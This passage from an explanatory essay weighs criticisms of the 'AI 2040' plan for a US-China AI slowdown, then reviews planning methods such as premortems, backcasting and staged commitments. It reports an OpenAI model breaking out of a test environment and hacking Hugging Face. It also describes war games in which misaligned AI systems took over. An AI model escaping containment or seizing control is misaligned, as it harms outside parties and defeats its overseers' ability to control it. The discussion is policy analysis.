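According to Mowshowitz, some critics say America would never accept the deal, and others say the same of China. One commentator, Yishan, thinks China might accept equality in AI but not an agreement that makes America's lead permanent. In the scenario, America keeps its lead in computing power. If China insists on equality and America insists on staying ahead, no agreement would satisfy both.

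Kokotajlo answers that the terms are negotiable. America would already make a large concession to China by giving up its lead in algorithms, because its companies would publish their methods. Negotiators could add other concessions on either side. But he acknowledges that China's leaders probably don't worry much about losing control of AI and think that time is on their side, and he expects them to refuse as long as they hold both views. The plan therefore needs them to change their minds about at least one, and the authors can do little to bring this about.

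He guesses that America, being ahead, is even less likely than China to want a deal, though he says he has no strong opinion.

A deal could also fail even if both governments want it. If smugglers have brought thousands of chips into China and the Chinese government doesn't know where they are, it can't prove that it isn't hiding them. American negotiators would suspect a secret project, and the talks might collapse. Kokotajlo concludes that America should either properly enforce its restrictions on chip exports or repeal them. Proponents hope success scenarios will expose gaps like this one, which can be closed years before any negotiation starts.

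His general reply to people who call the deal unrealistic is that it is unrealistic now but may not stay that way. He points out that the Soviet Union and the United States became allies soon after Hitler invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, although an alliance had seemed impossible. He also points to the Trump administration, which went from opposing AI regulation to ordering Anthropic to stop deploying its model Claude. Mowshowitz adds the lockdowns and cash payments of 2020, which almost no one expected that January.

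These examples show that governments sometimes reverse themselves quickly but, like the famous programmes of the past, they don't show how often. The war games have a similar weakness. People playing presidents agreed to a shutdown when things looked desperate enough, but they had no voters or generals to answer to. In about ten games, the organisers told players to assume that the two countries already wanted something like Plan A. Those games went much better on average, which is encouraging about the later steps but is not evidence about the hardest early ones.

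Ngo's criticism had more effect. He argued that domestic worries about AI might drive policy more than rivalry with China does. Kokotajlo now thinks the scenario concedes too much to the idea that America can't regulate until China does. He would rather have shown America regulating its own companies first, then inviting China to do the same, which he considers more plausible and a better strategy. Because Chinese companies copy a lot from American ones, he expects slower American progress to slow China as well.

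According to Hamamoto, the authors wrote a story because they think many policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. But Kokotajlo says he changed his mind about the order mainly because of feedback from other people. The authors had not noticed the problem in a year of writing, but their draft was specific enough for others to find it.

### Critics who think it would fail or do harm

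The plan seems too weak to some people who fear AI more than its authors do. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but doubted it would work as written. He expects people and AI systems working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He sees some hope in the attempt because it might produce evidence that persuades governments to stop altogether.

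The authors are sympathetic to a full stop, which they call Plan S. They prefer Plan A mainly because they expect any agreement to break down eventually, and they want alignment research to have progressed as far as possible by then. Alexander cites arms control as a precedent. The START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades before Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Two cases are very few, and they suggest opposite conclusions about whether a ten-year plan would last. Kokotajlo says he might switch to Plan S if he came to believe such agreements could hold for decades.

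Another weakness, according to a reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post, is that if researchers can publish freely, somebody may discover a method so efficient that a dangerous AI no longer needs a giant data centre. Controlling the chips would then achieve little. He wanted the law to stop researchers from sharing such discoveries. The replies were that Plan A does include attempts to slow progress in algorithms, and that banning discussion would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader asked what would happen once the American and Chinese governments both had such a method. Each could run it without the other knowing, so banning researchers from sharing it would not save the agreement either.

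Other critics think the plan is too strong. Naam accepts that the plan is meant to prevent authoritarianism, but he considers its proposals "profoundly authoritarian" and contrary to the spirit of the American constitution's protections for speech and privacy. Kokotajlo is frustrated that people accuse his team of proposing a global regulator. Under the plan, each country would regulate its own companies, and open research would let outsiders notice if a company or president trained an AI to serve their private interests. This is a good reply to the charge of world government, but it is less persuasive on surveillance, because governments would still have to track computing hardware and decide what companies may do with it.

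A compromise can have the faults of both extremes, so the attacks on the plan from opposite directions are weak evidence that it is good, though Mowshowitz takes them as a good sign. A slowdown, for example, might be long enough to deprive the public of useful medicines and still too short for researchers to solve alignment.

The most worrying objections concern what happens if governments carry out only part of the plan. Tom Davidson, who wrote the starting estimates for AGI based on Laplace's rule, compares the danger to dry tinder, because companies would keep building data centres during the slowdown and could race with far more computing power if the agreement collapsed. Kokotajlo gives the example of a project that is one year from superintelligence in 2029 but, after four years of new construction, might need only a month.

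The plan would protect the slowdown by making the new data centres easy to disable or destroy. Their chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. Alternatively, America could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that neither country could defend its own. Critics doubted that Canadian voters would allow this, while Kokotajlo reports that other people found the technical switches politically harder to accept than the foreign sites. He suggests doing both. This protection is another unprecedented achievement that the plan needs, and if it fails, the slowdown could leave people in more danger than no slowdown.

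Greenblatt believes the plan is robust enough that a partial or badly executed version would still help. The war games give some evidence against this. In one, the governments limited computing power but did not make research transparent. Alignment research made little progress for several years, then a new administration removed the limits, and misaligned AI systems took over. Kokotajlo recalls that something like this happened about twice. This is very little evidence, but it fits the theory of the second best.

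Kokotajlo thinks regulators are most likely to fail by approving an AI system they wrongly believe is safe, especially in the first years, when they have little experience.

### Was the hopeful story harder to believe?

If people dismiss success scenarios too easily, *AI 2040* should have had a worse reception than *AI 2027*. 80,000 Hours says that Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* had millions of readers, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance was one of them. There are no comparable figures for *AI 2040*. Mowshowitz's collection is the fullest record of how people responded. But he chose the reactions himself, mostly from people who argue about AI online, so the collection shows which objections people raised but not how common they are.

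The best single piece of evidence that such plans get neglected is Marius Hobbhahn's reaction to Plan A. Hobbhahn, who had co-written the list of success scenarios in 2022, first thought that "too many low probability things have to go right for this to work out". He noticed that he had gone straight from there to "therefore unrealistic", when he could have concluded that the problem is very hard and that this was the best available plan. If someone who had written success scenarios reacted this way, others probably do too. But he corrected himself and went on to call Plan A a good plan.

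Another reader, Tyler John, had the same first reaction and did not change his mind. He wanted more nimble plans, presumably ones that depend less on a particular course of events. This preference is sensible and not obviously a bias, since a planner can take a success scenario seriously and still look for a route with fewer necessary steps.

The two scenarios also differ in much more than tone. *AI 2027* was a forecast, so readers could find it interesting without having to support anything. *AI 2040* is a request for treaties and inspections, which invites objections about cost and freedom that a forecast can avoid. Its authors were already well known when they published it, and readers had seen another year of AI progress. *AI 2040* also covers a longer period, which gives readers more to disbelieve.

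The first scenario had two endings, a worse one in which a race continues and a better one in which people slow down. Critics complained that the scenario offered no practical way forward, and Mowshowitz compares the better ending to a desperate last throw in football. The complaint shows that at least some readers wanted a success scenario.

Researchers could test for the bias by giving all participants the same opening, randomly assigning them one of those two endings, and asking how realistic the story was and how likely they thought its outcome. The shared opening would keep the authors, style and technology the same. If participants rated the slowdown ending, but not the race ending, as less realistic than its probability justified, that would be direct evidence of the bias. It would be hard to decide what probability each ending deserves.

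### Events since July

Several events since July bear on the plan's early steps. Days after the plan was published, an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo thinks incidents like this might eventually make Chinese leaders worry about losing control. Later that month, according to Hamamoto, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". These events make it more believable that companies would go along with a slowdown, although signing a letter is a much smaller commitment than publishing one's research.

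The think tank IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* examines the letter's argument and finds evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says the resulting acceleration and risks are less well understood. It still recommends some preparation, partly because a public backlash could otherwise lead to badly designed laws, such as broad bans on new data centres. So someone who doubts the size of the danger can still support building the option to slow down.

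Also in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. This is the most direct evidence about the second step, but governments often hold talks that lead to nothing. Suppose that a forecaster gave an eventual deal a 10% chance in July. She thinks that such a dialogue would come first in 90% of the cases where a deal follows, and would happen anyway in 50% of the cases where none does. Her new estimate is:

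(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 17%

With these invented numbers, the announcement is good news but still leaves a deal unlikely. An agreement to let foreign inspectors into even one data centre would be much stronger evidence, because governments that weren't serious would rarely sign it.

The scenario's timing has become harder to defend. Hamamoto reports that the authors moved their forecasts slightly earlier in August. At the end of September, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that he saw about a 50% chance of AI systems taking over all of AI research by the end of 2028. The scenario has negotiations with China beginning in 2029, so his estimate implies about an even chance that the development the deal is meant to prevent will happen before talks start.

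In response, Kokotajlo's team published tentative proposals in August for American regulation that would not have to wait for China, including minimum shares of computing power for serving customers and for safety work. In his testimony, Kokotajlo suggested that the leading companies cut the share of computing power they use for AI research from about half to something like 10%. No company has agreed to this, and it would also be unprecedented, but it needs the consent of only one government.

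## Methods for planners, and the evidence for each

Outside readers found a problem in *AI 2040* that its authors had missed. Planners can use several exercises to catch such problems earlier. Most have had little testing. In the best-tested one, people imagine failure.

### Supposing that the plan has failed

A premortem is an exercise in which planners suppose that their plan has failed and explain why. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes how to run one. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete. Afterwards, the manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

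Klein wanted to reduce overconfidence and make it safe for people to voice doubts. An official at the coalition's health agency who expects the donors to quit can say so without seeming disloyal, because the leader has already told everyone to assume the campaign has failed.

The exercise relies on prospective hindsight, which means imagining that an event has already happened and then explaining it. In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly occurred than when they imagined that it might occur. According to *The premortem*, an online review of the evidence, the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein's article describes the result as a 30% improvement in people's ability to "correctly identify reasons", which is a much stronger claim, since the additional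 reasons may have been wrong.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during the H1N1 flu pandemic. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing either pros and cons or only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. But nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment can't show whether the lower confidence was more accurate.

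Another experiment had a better standard of comparison. In teams of four to six, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to give a torpedo a new kind of fuse. The plan came from a real case in which people had missed some rare and severe risks. Teams that used a premortem found more of those overlooked risks than teams that brainstormed, and independent judges rated more of their risks as both creative and plausible. However, there were only about twenty teams.

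The best evidence that premortems improve results comes from 52 army cadets, who worked in teams on six timed field exercises. They used the premortem for half the exercises and a standard military method for the rest. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls and fixated less on one approach, and they took no longer. The exercises lasted only minutes, so the results may not apply to a campaign that lasts twenty years.

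On longer projects, people may identify problems without changing the plan. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams that each spent a year making a video game. The average team listed about 18 possible reasons for failure and 17 remedies. Many of the reasons were that the game was too complicated, but few teams simplified theirs.

### Supposing that it has succeeded

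Prospective hindsight can also start from an imagined success. The coalition's leader could announce that health workers treated the last case in year nineteen, then ask everyone how it happened. If people avoid describing success because they fear looking naive, this should help them speak up, as a premortem helps doubters, because they can describe success without claiming that it is likely.

One of Klein's own examples suggests that useful ideas do stay hidden in this way. In a premortem for military planning software, a man who had been silent at the previous meeting said the software would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The developers then said they had already written a much faster method but had been reluctant to mention it.

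Few studies compare the two exercises directly. In *Premortem*, a conference poster, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) had 53 students judge a university's plan for handling a security breach. Some imagined that the plan had failed, some imagined that it had succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Only imagining failure changed confidence more than the control task did. This is weak evidence against the worry that imagining success makes people overconfident, since with fewer than twenty students in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

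*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), also a poster, reports much larger experiments. Its 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing were less confident than those who imagined succeeding, and they attributed more of the outcome to things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. The two groups did not differ in how much they then did to improve their results.

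Blaming things outside one's control could be a particular problem for a coalition, because what is outside one organisation's control is often another's job. In a premortem, the laboratory might write that the donors lost interest, while the donors might write that the vaccine was late. If asked to explain success, the laboratory might mostly credit its vaccine and hardly mention the truce. The coalition could avoid some of this by asking each organisation to explain another's step.

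These experiments measured confidence, blame and effort, whereas proponents of success scenarios mainly hope that planners will notice missing steps. A better test would give teams a plan with a hidden gap, such as a ceasefire with no nurses to work during it, and count how many teams found the gap after imagining that the plan had failed, imagining that it had succeeded, or just discussing it.

### Working backwards from the goal

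Backcasting is planning that starts from a desired end state and works back to the present. The Canadian researcher John Robinson introduced the term in 1982 for energy policy, building on Amory Lovins's work from the 1970s. In *Futures under glass* (1990), Robinson proposed it for changes over 20 to 100 years. In Sweden, Karl Dreborg argued that it suits problems that present trends help cause, and that extending those trends will never solve.

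The Dutch environmental agency PBL describes the procedure in *Building Bridges from the Present to Desired Futures*. Planners start with an ambitious vision, map the main routes to it, and identify the decisions needed soon to keep it within reach. For the coalition, a last case in year nineteen might require surveillance in every country by year fourteen. If training the staff takes eight years, it has to start by year six. A planner working forwards from this year's budget might not consider training until much later.

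Researchers have very rarely tested whether backcasting leads to better decisions. PBL helped organise an international workshop in 2011 on what works and what does not, but its participants compared examples from practice, so they couldn't tell what the same cities would have done without backcasting.

The nearest laboratory evidence concerns small personal tasks. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) reports four experiments in which people planned backwards from the end of a task, forwards from the start, or in whatever order they liked. Backward planners predicted that they would finish later than the others did. In the first experiment, people imagined getting ready for a date at eight o'clock. Women who planned backwards expected to be ready 32 minutes early on average, compared with 40 minutes for those who planned forwards and 44 for those who had no instructions.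 They also thought of slightly more steps. But they intended to start about half an hour later than the others, so their plans weren't obviously safer.

Working backwards may also make a goal look easier to reach. *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit* (Park, Lu and Hedgcock, 2017) found that it raised people's motivation and their expectation of success. Extra motivation could help sustain a twenty-year campaign, but other research with undergraduates found some sign of increased motivation for short-term goals and none for long-term ones. Higher expectations are useful only if people were too pessimistic before. A coalition that works backwards should therefore get its probability estimates from someone who didn't take part in the planning.

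### Several scenarios instead of one

Scenario planners try to stop organisations from relying entirely on a single forecast. They describe several futures and ask how well each strategy would work in each one. The coalition might consider one future in which the great powers cooperate and one in which they don't, and find that refrigerated depots are useful in both but a plan for mobile teams is useful in only one.

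The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* reviewed evaluations of scenario planning and listed where more evidence is needed. Success is hard to measure because preparing for a hostile world may have been sensible even if the world turns out friendly. A reasonable trial would give similar organisations the same decision, assign some of them at random to use scenarios, and judge how well each organisation's choice would do across many possible futures.

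The number of scenarios also grows very quickly as uncertain features are added. The research group Convergence Analysis describes a study that combined fourteen uncertain features of the future of AI, with 47 possible values between them, and got more than 15 million scenarios. The researchers reduced these to four by using expert forecasts to identify which values tend to go together, so the four are only as reliable as those forecasts.

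Convergence Analysis suggests that a theory of victory should be plausible, guide action, and describe a success that lasts. Planners can easily forget the third condition. The group points out that a 1% annual chance of disaster adds up to about 63% over a century. By the same arithmetic, a disease that survives only in laboratory freezers will probably return within a century if there is a 1% chance each year that a sample escapes. The coalition's success scenario should therefore continue past the last case and cover what happens to the samples.

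### Past cases, and questions that would change the estimate

Reference class forecasting addresses the habit of predicting from the plan alone. A planner collects comparable past projects, looks at the whole range of their results, and places the new project within that range. If a fifth of comparable vaccine programmes took more than twice as long as planned, a board that will accept a one-in-five risk of delay should allow twice the planned time.

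Knowing about past cases may not be enough to correct an optimistic forecast. In one of the experiments by Buehler and colleagues, the optimism about deadlines disappeared when people had to connect their past experience explicitly with their prediction. This supports the method for everyday tasks. To test it on large projects, researchers would have to record forecasts made with and without it at the start and see which came closer to the outcome. According to the dam study, a planner who corrects only her cost estimates may reject projects worth building.

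No past campaign contained all four of the coalition's steps, but a forecaster can look for a reference class for each one. Health agencies have built national surveillance systems before, and armies have sometimes let vaccinators through. The forecaster can start from those records and adjust for what is new, as long as she estimates how likely each step is given that the earlier ones succeeded.

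Conditional forecasting helps when people disagree about a distant outcome. In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament on existential risks, skilled forecasters' and AI experts' estimates of AI risk had not converged after months of debate. The institute has since worked on question trees, in which forecasters start from a distant outcome and look for earlier events that would change their estimates of it. If two people disagree about the outcome but agree on which earlier event would change their estimates, they can at least watch for that event.

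Suppose that the forecaster puts eradication at 21% and asks whether two armies will let vaccinators into one district for a month this year. She thinks there is a 40% chance that they will. If they do, her estimate will rise to 38%, and if they don't, it will fall to 10%:

0.4 × 38% + 0.6 × 10% ≈ 21%

The question is useful because its two answers lead to very different estimates and neither answer is close to certain. The sum also checks whether her estimates are consistent. If she had said 38% and 20%, the average would be 27%, and she would have to change at least one of her numbers. The main weakness is that a tree consists almost entirely of guesses about how much a surprise would change someone's mind, which people find hard to imagine. The final outcome may also be decades away, so it is hard to show that using trees makes forecasters more accurate.

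### Picturing the goal and the obstacle

The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen developed mental contrasting, in which a person imagines that her wish has come true and then thinks about the main obstacle she now faces. Many versions add an if-then plan, such as "if the minister cancels the meeting, I will call her deputy". The exercise is meant to keep pleasant daydreams from replacing work. Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, have found small to moderate benefits on average, mostly for personal goals such as exercising or studying.

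*Tackling upcoming projects* adapts mental contrasting for teams as an "event preview", in which colleagues discuss an upcoming project and the results they want. But mental contrasting strengthens commitment mainly in people who already expect to succeed, while those who expect to fail tend to give up the goal.

For personal goals this is often an advantage, since it helps people give up hopeless ones. It could harm the coalition, where a board member may believe that eradication has a 0.01% chance when the true figure is 21%. Contrasting the last case with the present war would probably make her give up more firmly. The coalition should check its estimate of the odds before using the exercise.

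### Promises that depend on other promises

In the four-organisation game, each organisation stays out because it doubts that the others will join. Unlike these exercises, a conditional commitment solves that problem. Each organisation signs a promise to pay its 5 units only if all the others sign too.

An unconditional promise was worthwhile only if the laboratory put the chance of the other three joining, *r*, above about 24%. With a conditional promise, the laboratory pays nothing unless the campaign goes ahead, so its expected gain is about 16*r*. This is positive for any *r* above zero, so the laboratory can sign even if it thinks the others probably won't.

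Governments already use this device. The Paris Agreement took effect only after at least 55 countries with at least 55% of the world's emissions had joined. In laboratory games, players generally contribute more to a shared goal if they get their money back when the group falls short. Those players risk small sums for less than an hour, so the results are weak evidence about twenty-year promises.

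A conditional commitment removes the fear of joining alone, but it doesn't stop a partner from quitting in year fifteen. It also gives each organisation a veto, which any of them might use to demand better terms. Getting everyone to sign is harder in a large group. If ten organisations each have an independent 95% chance of signing, the chance that all ten do is 60%. The coalition could set a lower threshold, but only if the campaign would still be worth running without some members.

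### Working through the eradication plan

The coalition can combine several of these methods. First, people from all four organisations write a success scenario of a few pages, working back from the last case. They describe who does what and in which year, which should reveal the missing nurses.

Next they list the steps and any causes the steps share, such as relations between the great powers. Forecasters then estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones succeed, and a spreadsheet multiplies the estimates. In the example of the friendly and hostile worlds, the result was 21%.

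Suppose that each step costs 5 units. If the coalition starts all four at once, it spends 20 units whatever happens. If it does them one at a time and stops at the first failure, it always pays for the first step, but has only a 50% chance of reaching the second, 34% of reaching the third and 26% of reaching the fourth:

5 × (1 + 0.50 + 0.34 + 0.26) = 10.5

This almost halves the expected spending, and the chance of eradication is still 21%. The coalition also gets new estimates along the way.

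| Successes so far | Chance of joint success | Expected further cost | Least that eradication must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 10.5 | 51 |
| 1 | 41% | 11.0 | 27 |
| 2 | 60% | 8.8 | 15 |
| 3 | 79% | 5.0 | 6 |

The last column is the expected further cost divided by the chance of joint success. Eradication must be worth at least 97 units to justify starting everything at once, but only 51 units if the coalition goes step by step. A campaign that isn't worth committing to all at once can therefore still be worth pursuing in stages.

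The first step had a 50% chance of success, so its success doubles the estimated chance that the whole plan succeeds, from about 21% to 41%. If that step had been 95% likely to succeed, its success would have raised the estimate only to about 22%. A step that takes few resources and might well fail is therefore a good one to try first.

For two independent steps, A and B, with costs *c* and chances of success *p*, doing A first costs less on average if:

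c(A) / (1 − p(A)) < c(B) / (1 − p(B))

The coalition should start with the step that has the lowest score, which is its cost divided by its chance of ending the campaign. A $10 million survey with a 30% chance of finding the disease in wild animals scores $33 million. Suppose a one-month truce in a single district costs $30 million to arrange and has a 60% chance of failing, in which case the coalition would give up. The truce scores $50 million. The $1 billion vaccine, with a 50% chance of failing, scores $2 billion. So the order should be the survey, the local truce, then the vaccine. When steps share a common cause, this rule is only a rough guide, and the coalition may want to try the local truce earlier because it also gives information about the other steps.

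Doing the steps in sequence also delays eradication, by fifteen years if each step takes five. The delay matters only in the 21% of cases where the campaign succeeds. Since working in sequence saves an expected 9.5 units, the delay is worthwhile unless each extra year of disease costs more than about 3 units. An extra year of a pandemic would cost far more than that, which is why governments paid for vaccine trials and factories at the same time.

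The steps of a real plan also overlap. The donors can't finish twenty years of payments before the laboratory starts work. They could instead promise the money in instalments and release each one when a step succeeds, but preparations with long lead times, such as recruiting the nurses, would have to be funded early.

Finally, the coalition writes its stopping rules before it starts, when nobody has a job to protect. A rule should name a result, a date and the person who decides. For example, the agency's director might have to freeze hiring if no vaccine has survived four weeks at 40 °C by the end of year six. Such a rule might have helped the game developers who saw that their designs were too complicated but kept them anyway.

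A rule can also be too strict, because tests sometimes fail for reasons that don't matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a lasting truce is possible. If it is, a local truce works 80% of the time, and if it isn't, a local truce works 20% of the time. One failed local truce lowers the chance that a lasting truce is possible to 20%, and a second, independent failure lowers it to about 6%. Stopping after the first failure would be hasty if another attempt requires few resources. The smallpox campaign would have ended too soon under a rule that treated the disease's return to Bangladesh as final.

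### Keeping the story from raising the odds

The main danger in this procedure comes from the first step. The people who write the success scenario will picture it in detail for weeks, and just imagining an event can make it seem more likely.

Going step by step gives some protection against an inflated estimate. Suppose eradication is worth 80 units and writing the story raises the coalition's estimate of the chance of success from 21%, the true figure, to 30%. At 30%, starting everything at once seems worthwhile, because the expected benefit is 24 units and the cost is 20. At 21%, the expected benefit is only about 17 units, so starting everything at once would be a mistake. Going step by step costs 10.5 units and is worthwhile at either figure.

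The coalition should also have the scenario rated by people who didn't write it, since people were optimistic about meeting deadlines on their own tasks but not on other people's. The raters need some expertise, but raters who all work in the field of the step they are judging may be too harsh, as the specialists who reviewed medical grants perhaps were.

A good story can still sway raters who work separately. To check for this, the coalition can give half of them the full scenario and the other half a plain list of the steps with the same evidence. If those who read the story give higher numbers, the coalition can ask why. If someone points to a real connection that the list left out, such as that a working vaccine would help persuade the donors, the coalition should add it to the list and ask both groups again. If nobody can name a reason, it should use the lower numbers.

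Raters will try harder to be accurate if their reward depends on it. A common method is to charge each rater a penalty of (*p* − outcome)², where *p* is the probability of success she reports and the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A rater who believes that the vaccine has a 50% chance expects a penalty of 0.25 if she reports 50% and 0.34 if she reports 80%, so she does best by reporting what she believes. The coalition can settle these payments as each step finishes, without waiting twenty years for the last case.

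But people don't learn to combine probabilities from rewards. Nilsson and colleagues used a rule of this kind to set their students' bonuses, and the overestimates remained. The raters should therefore estimate the probability of each step and let a computer multiply the estimates.

### When to give up a success scenario

Some discoveries should end a scenario immediately, such as finding the disease in wild animals that nobody can vaccinate. The same applies when a necessary step and its substitutes have all failed, and the people responsible can't say what they would change in another attempt.

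More often, the case against continuing will build gradually. The coalition should stop when the chance of joint success multiplied by the value of eradication falls below the expected cost of what remains. Money already spent doesn't count, so after one success in the example, the coalition should continue only if eradication is worth at least 27 units, whether the first step cost 5 units or 50. If stopping would do harm, as when people have lost their immunity, the comparison should also include the cost of winding down safely.

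A scenario may also be worth dropping because a better one has appeared. If a new drug cures carriers in a single dose, the coalition might reach its goal without the truce, and it would be foolish to keep negotiating only because the old scenario included one.

A questionable date or the lack of a precedent is a much weaker reason to doubt the story. A reader who finds the whole story hard to believe should say which step she would bet against, and at what odds.
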